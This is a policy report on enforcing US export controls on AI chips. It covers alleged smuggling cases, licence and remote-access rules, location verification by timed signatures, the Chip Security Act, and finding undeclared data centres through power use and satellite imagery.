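If the allegations are true, this case shows a serious weakness in oversight that relies on paperwork, because the chips still left after compliance staff noticed warning signs. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the server maker's compliance staff held shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Two of the accused allegedly worked to remove the holds and influence the audits, and false leases allegedly suggested that the buyer had enough data-centre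 space. The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for an audit in August 2025 and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection that December. An inspector who read serial numbers from working chips would have been much harder to fool.

Epoch AI cites press figures showing that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Megaspeed is an offshoot of the Chinese company 7Road, according to a letter released by Senator Cotton's office. The investigation into Megaspeed has produced no announced charges.

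In a nuclear-style balance, the other 50,000 would be unaccounted for. This doesn't prove that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. The senator's letter mentions a report that American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Boxed chips would explain part of a gap like this, whether they were waiting to be installed or to be shipped elsewhere.

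The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025, and did an end-use check with Singaporean officers that June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. If there had been a register, Commerce would have had the sales records before it opened the case.

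According to NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026), Singapore's police did not find enough evidence of an offence over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but inquiries into Megaspeed and six people continue. Malaysian authorities are checking whether chips that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm imported were sent elsewhere. Megaspeed says all its operations are lawful.

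### What brought the cases to light

Records exposed one of the four cases, according to the government, which says Commerce began looking into Megaspeed after its own monitoring for diversion turned up suspicious activity. The Justice Department did not identify the first clue in its announcements about the $160 million and $2.5 billion cases. It is also unclear what led officers to the shipments they stopped in the November 2025 case. Seizures played a part in two of the four cases, but officers usually need a clue before they know which shipment to stop.

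Singapore charged three people with fraud in early 2025 over $390 million worth of servers, after what Fortune (2025) describes as an anonymous tip-off. Journalists uncovered the $120 million order. Of the six cases, one came to light through records, one through an informant and one through journalists, while it is unclear how the other three began. Six cases are too few to rank the methods, and the government had an interest in crediting its own monitoring, since it published the Megaspeed timeline while under criticism for acting slowly.

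Records are more clearly useful once investigators have a suspect. As Epoch AI points out, detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching repeat offenders can reveal their earlier shipments. The invoices then show how many chips the suspect bought and from whom. By then, though, many of the chips may be in China, where American officials cannot recover them.

Public documents in the destination country can also help track chips. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, construction contracts and similar documents and found over $3 billion in projects that depended on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. The total includes buildings and power supply as well as chips, so it can't be used to work out the number of chips.

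Grunewald and Fist want the government to pay informants, using the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme as a model. That programme gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. It has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. In April 2025, senators introduced a bipartisan bill for a similar programme at BIS, and a whistleblower bill was before the Senate in May 2026.

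Rewards for informants seem well suited to exposing this kind of smuggling. A scheme that fills warehouses with replica servers needs drivers, warehouse staff and clerks, and any of them could report it. Rewards would work less well for chips already in China, where an informant would risk punishment by the state.

### What licence figures leave out

Licences are the most official records in the system, but they don't show whether the approved exports took place. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to Chinese customers. According to figures attributed to a House committee, exports of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies were approved between then and May 2026. If all of these were H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, the approvals would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

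Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were licensed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing on 14 July 2026 that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026). A customer with a licence may decide not to order, or the seller may have no chips to spare. China's government can also block the purchase, as it did when it restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington had allowed sales to resume. Recording approved chips as delivered could overstate China's stock by hundreds of thousands.

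The Commerce Department has given Congress a confidential list of H200 licence applications and their status, according to The Standard (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Congress can therefore ask about individual licences, but outside researchers cannot check the figures.

Company accounts give only limited information about where chips go. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). This figure is based on where customers have their headquarters, so it does not show which country received the goods. It also does not show how many of the goods were AI chips.

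Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also make smuggled chips harder to count. FDD, a think tank that favours strict controls, argues that the Commerce Department left a loophole when it dropped the January 2025 rule without saying whether sellers still needed licences for these subsidiaries. But *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, interprets older rules as still requiring them. The department closed the gap with guidance in mid-2026, but let companies that had already bought chips without a licence keep using them for the time being. Nobody knows how many chips this involves, and whether they count as smuggled depends on which reading of the law was right.

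### Renting chips instead of buying them

Even when records of chips' owners and locations are accurate, a Chinese company can rent time on servers in, say, Malaysia, send its data over the internet and download the finished model. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed this.

BIS had long held that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. In May 2025 it warned suppliers to treat the training of models for Chinese companies as a sign of possible military use, but it did not impose a general ban. Senator Maria Cantwell later cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

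A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, because the operator of a foreign data centre needs permission if it starts serving such a customer above the limit.

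The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, these chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month and match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about four months. The rule restricts large-scale renting but still allows training runs that an international agreement might forbid.

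The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A customer that rented smaller amounts from several unconnected providers might stay below the limit at each one, unless it linked the sites for one job. No single provider would have the records to notice the customer's combined use.

Enforcement depends on what cloud providers know about their customers. Foreign data centres must check whether each customer has direct or indirect owners in a restricted country, and chip suppliers must ask for the results. If a data centre refuses or cannot answer, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the supplier is treated as knowing about a forbidden use. This gives suppliers a reason to ask, which the older rules mostly did not. The rule also covers an intermediary that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, but the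 provider must find out who the intermediary is working for. Shell companies can hide the real customer, much as they hide the real buyer of a chip.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are also exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Whether a large Chinese customer needs a licence can therefore depend on what the chips are computing, which an ownership check does not reveal.

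The new rule will also give BIS records of many third-country sales that previously only the companies recorded. Suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. American companies can still send chips to their own operations in the first five countries without a licence if they file monthly reports.

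A cloud company could argue in court that BIS exceeded its powers by issuing the rule. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had backed the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS then issued the rule without waiting for the bill to become law.

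Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones in one respect, because a provider that discovers a forbidden customer can cut off access the same day, while nobody can recall a server from China. It will take time to see how often providers do this, because those already serving restricted customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence.

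## Can a chip prove where it is after it has been sold?

BIS often knows an exported chip's intended destination, but rarely where it went next. Location verification is a technical check that a chip already sold is roughly where its owner says it is. The leading method measures how long a message takes to travel between the chip and a server at a known location. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals rarely reach chips inside data centres and, according to IAPS's 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips*, are too easy to fake.

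### From delay to distance

The chip needs a secret key, a long number stored in a protected part of the hardware. H100s already have one. A check then takes five steps:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses its secret key to compute a signature for that number.
3. The chip sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the certificate that the manufacturer issued for that chip.
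5. The server converts the time into a distance.

Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time. The conversion uses the speed of signals in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, which is two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum:

maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spends at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to this limit, whether the cause is distance, a busy network or the time the chip takes to compute its signature.

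Internet traffic often takes long detours, so the limit can be far larger than the real distance. IAPS cites data that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. Seoul and Shanghai are much closer together, but the average round trip between them took about 356 milliseconds. The formula converts that time to a limit of 35,600 km, which covers the whole planet.

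Delay cannot make a distant chip look near, however. A round trip over fibre to a chip 3,000 km away takes at least 30 milliseconds, and any hold-up adds to that time. An owner who deliberately slows the replies makes it harder to rule out a forbidden location, but the authority can set a deadline and refuse to clear any chip that misses it.

Speeding up the reply is a more serious form of cheating. A fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is if the distance is calculated from ordinary internet delays, but not if it is calculated from the speed of light in fibre. Radio or laser links can be faster than fibre, so a very cautious authority could use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. IAPS expects that this stricter test would often fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half the time.

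### Tokyo or Shanghai?

IAPS worked through an example with real network measurements. A Japanese company installs a chip in central Tokyo, and the nearest server is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka. That limit is more than twice the real distance, but it still rules out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 km. The authority can then no longer rule out China and has a reason to investigate, though not proof that the chip is there.

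The stricter test would put the honest owner under suspicion too. At 300 km per millisecond, the limit for the Tokyo chip becomes about 1,400 km, which is far enough to include Shanghai.

Using more servers narrows the area because the chip must be within its distance limit from every server. If two servers 1,500 km apart each put the chip within 1,000 km, it must be where the two circles overlap, a lens-shaped area about 500 km wide and 1,300 km long. An unsigned design document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that each server take about 20 measurements and keep the shortest, which contains the least network delay. The design would flag a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days. The document cites experiments that located machines to within about 100 km, using 80 servers in Europe and 450 in the United States.

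That is precise enough to tell most countries apart, but it can fail near borders. Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia are only about 100 km apart, and one extra millisecond of delay is enough to hide that distance. The method also cannot distinguish a declared facility from a warehouse across town, because even a 1-millisecond round trip to a server in Columbus would show only that a chip was within 100 km of the server. IAPS thinks that several servers in each city might make it possible to check single data centres, at greater cost. For now, the method suits export controls much better than an international agreement that confines chips to particular facilities.

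### What it adds to paper records

An authority can repeat a location check every day, whereas shipping papers describe only one delivery. For the $120 million order that went to China through Malaysia, daily checks would have confirmed that the chips were in or near Malaysia until they left. After that, the chips' responses would have stopped or arrived too late to confirm that location. Investigators could then have asked questions within days, while the shell company probably still existed.

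Signatures also make replicas much less useful, because a dummy server with a copied serial-number sticker has no secret key and cannot answer a challenge. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that inspectors also use signatures during visits, first screening chips by serial number and then getting a signature from a running chip.

Location checks do little to enforce the new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. As Hoefer (2025) points out in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Telling these uses apart by what the chip computes would require different hardware.

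### When a chip doesn't answer

Chips cannot respond to a location check while they are in a crate or a warehouse, switched off, broken or cut off from the internet for security reasons. Most data centres also block unexpected messages from outside, so owners have to change their network settings before any check can work.

Some chips will stop responding simply because they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, hardware failure alone would cause about 4,500 out of a million exported chips to stop responding each year.

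A smuggler's simplest option is to stop the chips from responding to location checks. The chips would still work normally, because the check only reports location and does not disable anything. The authority would therefore get a list of chips that had stopped responding, including many that had not been smuggled, and would seldom see a smuggled chip reported in Shanghai.

The list's usefulness depends on the other records. With a register, the authority could look up the last owner of each silent chip and ask for a repair record, a resale report or an inspection of the warehouse. Forty scattered failures among a million chips would mean little, but 2,000 chips from one new company going silent in the same week would justify an inspection in person. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would generate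 leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET proposes making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands.

The method also depends on nobody copying the chip's secret key, because anyone who had it could make another computer answer from the permitted country while the real chip ran elsewhere. The AI chip usually relies on an ordinary processor in the same server to pass on its messages, so the design must prevent that processor from copying the key. Each chip has its own key, so stealing thousands of them one at a time would be laborious. A flaw shared by a whole generation of chips would be a much more serious threat, because it could make all their keys easier to steal.

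### Inspections, returned chips and company statements

According to Newsroom America, the draft Chip Security Act allows inspections and company attestations as well as timed messages, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require.

Inspections can find chips that are switched off or still in boxes, and they suit data centres that stay off the internet, but they are slow and expensive. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors obtain the names and credentials of company representatives before a visit, because in the Supermicro case one of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

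An auditor could inspect chips over live video instead of travelling to the site. The auditor could tell staff which rack to open or ask them to hold up a code, which would make it harder for them to play an old recording. AI-generated video is a growing threat to this method, and Avellar and Grunewald rate live video below a visit.

Avellar and Grunewald rate random inspections more highly. BIS would pick chips at random from a register and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest American embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check and return them. This would also work for chips in storage, which timed messages miss. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise counterfeits, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where diversion is common, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. CSET considers checks by post and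 by video less robust than timed messages, and prefers timed messages backed by physical inspections.

A company attestation is a signed statement that the chips are where they should be. It costs little, and a false one might help prosecutors later. But it is much like the buyer declarations BIS already relies on, and smugglers have lied in those. If the Commerce Department accepted attestations alone, the law would probably achieve little more than existing paperwork does.

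### What companies already use

Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. This is much easier than policing exports, because Google controls the chips, buildings and networks and has no reason to falsify the chips' location.

Researchers have also demonstrated timed checks on Nvidia's H100s. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they used servers from Google's cloud service, which suggests that the operator of a full system could rent much of the equipment. The demonstration showed that existing chips can answer signed challenges, but it was a rudimentary prototype, so it did not show how well the method would resist a determined smuggler.

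Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data about the chips to an Nvidia service. The program is open source, so customers can read its code. It can collect data but not change how the chips run. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the software as using communication delays, among other data, to assess where chips are.

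The software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software apparently remains optional for other customers. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

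Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, probably around 1% of the world's AI chips or less. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works with three generations of chips, but cryptographically confirms the hardware's identity only for the two newest. The H100 and H200 belong to the oldest. Even for newer chips, a valid signature does not prove where they are. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a rival system based on mobile networks, points out that Nvidia's existing service for checking chips confirms the state of their firmware but not their location. The location has to come from the timing, and Nvidia has not said exactly how it will establish a chip's location during government audits.

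A seller that checks its own customers also has a conflict of interest. CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House. The Senate version would have required the most advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the government to explore location verification.

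The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, the same month prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. The committee's version extended the Commerce Department's deadline from 180 days to one year. It also required the department to study further safeguards against theft and misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

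A scandal at Nvidia then helped the bill. In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials regarded a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a Chinese intelligence asset. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the affair prompted a bipartisan push to put stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

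Tim Scott, who leads the Senate Banking Committee, was the last committee chair whose consent the sponsors needed. On 3 December 2026, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that he had signalled his support. Eastland reported that he had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, which had changed little.

As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the text of the defence bill, and Congress had not passed it. The White House could still ask for changes. The bill looks likely to pass, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Even if it becomes law this month, the Commerce Department will still have to choose the mechanism, which could take until December 2027 on the March timetable.

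### Would it work, and who would object?

The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", which conflicts with Foster's account of what Nvidia, one of its members, told him in private. Nvidia never put its view in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad now supports Foster's account more strongly than his memory of any meeting does.

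The two claims may also rest on different meanings of "feasible". The association is right if the word means finding every smuggled chip, but the arithmetic and the H100 demonstration suggest that companies can confirm that a connected chip is in Japan and not in China. Scher and Thiergart rated this kind of tracking as highly feasible but imprecise, and expected it to take two to four years. IAPS estimated that it could take as little as six months, assuming that a firmware update is enough and no new hardware is needed.

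China's government raised a different concern in 2025, when it questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently in part because of the bill. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or "kill switches" (features that would let somebody disable them remotely). Supporters of the bill answer that a timed reply needs neither. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes leaves companies free to add them. It says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

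Foreign buyers may not find this reassuring, especially since Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The licence would be verified before the chip could connect. Some buyers might turn to Huawei instead, although its chips were well behind Nvidia's. This concern applies more to lawful customers in places like Malaysia and the Gulf than to buyers of smuggled chips in China, who would not choose a supplier for its privacy policy anyway.

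Hoefer warns that tracking features could give hackers new ways in and reveal where important data centres are. The risk of hacking depends on the quality of the firmware, and it is a reason to keep inspections as an option for sites that need to stay offline. The risk of revealing locations seems modest when tracking only places a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, but a central database linking owners, chips and addresses would be a target for attackers.

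Cost is probably the weakest objection. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald use higher figures of up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia's revenue is about $12.5 million every 15 minutes. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

These estimates leave out the cost of investigating chips that don't respond. At the $1,000 per inspection that Schneider and colleagues allowed, visiting 4,500 chips a year would add $4.5 million annually, and real visits abroad would surely cost more. Hoefer argues that honest companies would bear most of the burden while experienced smugglers found ways around it. That is a fair description if nobody investigates the chips that don't respond. BIS had only one officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia,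 and a longer list of suspicious chips would not have helped that officer much.

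## What can electricity use reveal about undeclared data centres?

An AI chip needs electricity to run, even if a smuggler has stopped it from answering location checks. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Thousands of chips in one place therefore need a heavy-duty power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, and either can draw attention to an undeclared data centre.

### From one chip to a whole site

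An H100 draws up to 700 watts, the figure that Scher and colleagues use. Including its share of the server's other parts, such as ordinary processors, memory and fans, raises this to nearly 1.3 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its survey of AI data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment, such as storage and network switches. It then multiplies the result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for most other operators, to cover cooling and electrical losses. By that method, each H100 adds between 1.7 and 2 kilowatts to the site's demand.

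A site's total demand is therefore about two and a half to three times what its chips draw, so it matters which figure a source quotes. The table's comparisons with homes use Scher and Thiergart's ratio of 6 megawatts (MW) to about 5,500 American homes. The last comparison relies on Epoch AI, which says just under 50 MW could power a small city like Albany, New York.

| H100s | Chips alone | Servers | Whole site | Similar to the whole site |
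|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 20 kW | 28–33 kW | 25–30 homes |
| 100 | 70 kW | 130 kW | 170–200 kW | 160–190 homes |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 1.3 MW | 1.7–2 MW | 1,600–1,900 homes |
| 5,000 | 3.5 MW | 6.4 MW | 9–10 MW | 8,000–9,300 homes |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 13 MW | 17–20 MW | 16,000–19,000 homes |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 130 MW | 170–200 MW | about four Albanys |

All of these are peak figures. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity because chips sit idle or need maintenance. The company in Ohio might therefore need a 10 MW connection for its 5,000 chips, while its monthly bill would show average use of only 6 or 7 MW.

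Ranking sites by power can also give the wrong order for computing capacity. In Epoch AI's survey, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, ranks first by power, with 1,037 MW of computing equipment, but its chips are equivalent to only 818,000 H100s. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has 946 MW of equipment and the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, or about 50% more computing capacity per watt.

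### Where the evidence comes from

Utility meter records are the most direct evidence. Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, while a data centre's demand stays high around the clock. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) identify this flat pattern as the one to look for in the records. An authority could ask for the records in a country that cooperates. In countries that don't, spies could obtain them, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The paper also cites a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's reported growth with its electricity use and suspected that the growth figures were too high.

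Requests for new grid connections can give earlier warning, because a company has to arrange its power supply before it switches anything on. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new large loads in 2024, many of them data centres.

Some governments also make operators report their energy use. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 350 H100s. It exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection, which a rival government would most want to know about.

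In the United States, Epoch AI gets much of its information from permits that builders file with local authorities. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than that. Local governments also differ in what they publish.

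Satellite images don't depend on anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. When its researchers learned from a newspaper that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. But the newspaper had narrowed the search to one county, and the same clues don't work everywhere. In China, for example, substations are often indoors.

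Heat images look promising for finding deliberately hidden data centres. Wasil and colleagues expect a large computing facility's heat to be difficult to mask, but there is little published evidence on how well satellites can detect it. Epoch AI sometimes uses heat images from drones to tell when a known data centre has started running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details about 3.5 metres across, which might be enough to pick out a hot building or row of coolers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect satellite and aerial images, including infrared, to help most when inspectors can also visit the suspect site.

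### Counting fans

Epoch AI often estimates a site's power by working backwards from its cooling equipment. An analyst identifies the type of equipment in a high-resolution image and counts the units and the fans on each one. A statistical model then estimates how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI built the model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas give the rest:

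power of computing equipment = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

power of whole site = power of computing equipment × 1.2 to 1.4

The cooling overhead is there because power supplies and lights give off heat too.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. The model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

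Most of the estimates are less exact. The product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be as much as twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. When Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. They agree partly because Epoch AI had used the same comparisons to adjust the model. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably has between about 70 and 140 MW.

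Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of chips. Amazon isn't trying to hide anything, so a government that wanted to hide a site could presumably conceal its cooling equipment at least as well.

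Epoch AI therefore compares several sources where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six sources, including direct reports of the site's power, the cooling equipment and the chips. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

It then estimates the number of chips from the site's power. If the type of chip is unknown, it assumes the site contains the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. An authority that found an undeclared site with no known owner couldn't make this assumption, and would have to consider everything from old A100s to the newest models.

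By 27 November 2026, the survey covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of computing equipment, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overhead. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. A few days later, Epoch AI estimated that the survey covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The survey has also begun to cover less open countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

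The rest of the world's AI compute is not necessarily hidden, because there are many sites Epoch AI hasn't looked for. It starts with the largest and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it also says it misses many sites below 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of compute. A 100 MW site could run about 50,000 H100s, ten times as many as the company in Ohio has.

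### Two sites from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested ordinary satellite photographs on two known data centres. It concluded that the photographs are good for following construction, but poor for finding a site or seeing what happens once it is running.

The first site was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, which was consistent with images from that month. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame didn't seem close to completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its completion date from 2025 to December 2026. An authority that relied on company announcements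 would have expected the site to open more than a year too early.

The second site was Colossus, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, which has about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published an image that marked two substations, one supplying 8 MW and one planned to supply 150 MW. A later image showed a third substation about as large as the planned one, so the study inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. This estimate matched the utility's announcement that xAI had asked for another 150 MW.

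The estimate from cooling equipment was much less precise. Epoch AI's calculations gave between 200 and 500 MW for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW. By the method used in the table, a site in that range could run anywhere from 100,000 to nearly 300,000 H100s. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's survey, so this was not an independent test of the method.

At Colossus, people also looked for unregistered power equipment and found it. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 to check this showed 35. xAI began removing turbines after public complaints. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The search succeeded because people in Memphis knew where to look and had a permit to compare with the photographs.

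Searching a whole region would be much harder. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to see cleared land but not fans. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. One set covering Ohio's roughly 116,000 square kilometres would cost at least $1.7 million, and someone would then have to examine the images.

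### Why medium-sized clusters are hard to find

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres, partly because electricity use is too weak a signal to reveal the medium-sized clusters that distributed training could combine. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity, so a government could put the chips in one of them without making its electricity use look unusual. They also cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI.

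A forbidden training run can use little electricity. At half their peak speed, 5,000 H100s take under five days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Their servers use about 720 megawatt-hours in that time, roughly what 75 American homes use in a year. An inspector could rule out a run of this size at a site that had used far less electricity, at least if the site had no better chips than H100s. But thousands of ordinary businesses use more than that, so high electricity use would not prove that a site had done such a run.

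Wasil and colleagues proposed estimating a site's FLOP from its energy use, but they concede that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

Better chips make the problem worse each year. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. After three years, the computing that needed 6 MW would need only:

6 MW ÷ 1.6³ ≈ 1.5 MW

An authority's power cut-off could also become too generous over time. If the authority watched only for sites with at least 10 MW of servers, it would miss clusters of up to about 8,000 H100s now and clusters with up to four times that computing capacity in three years.

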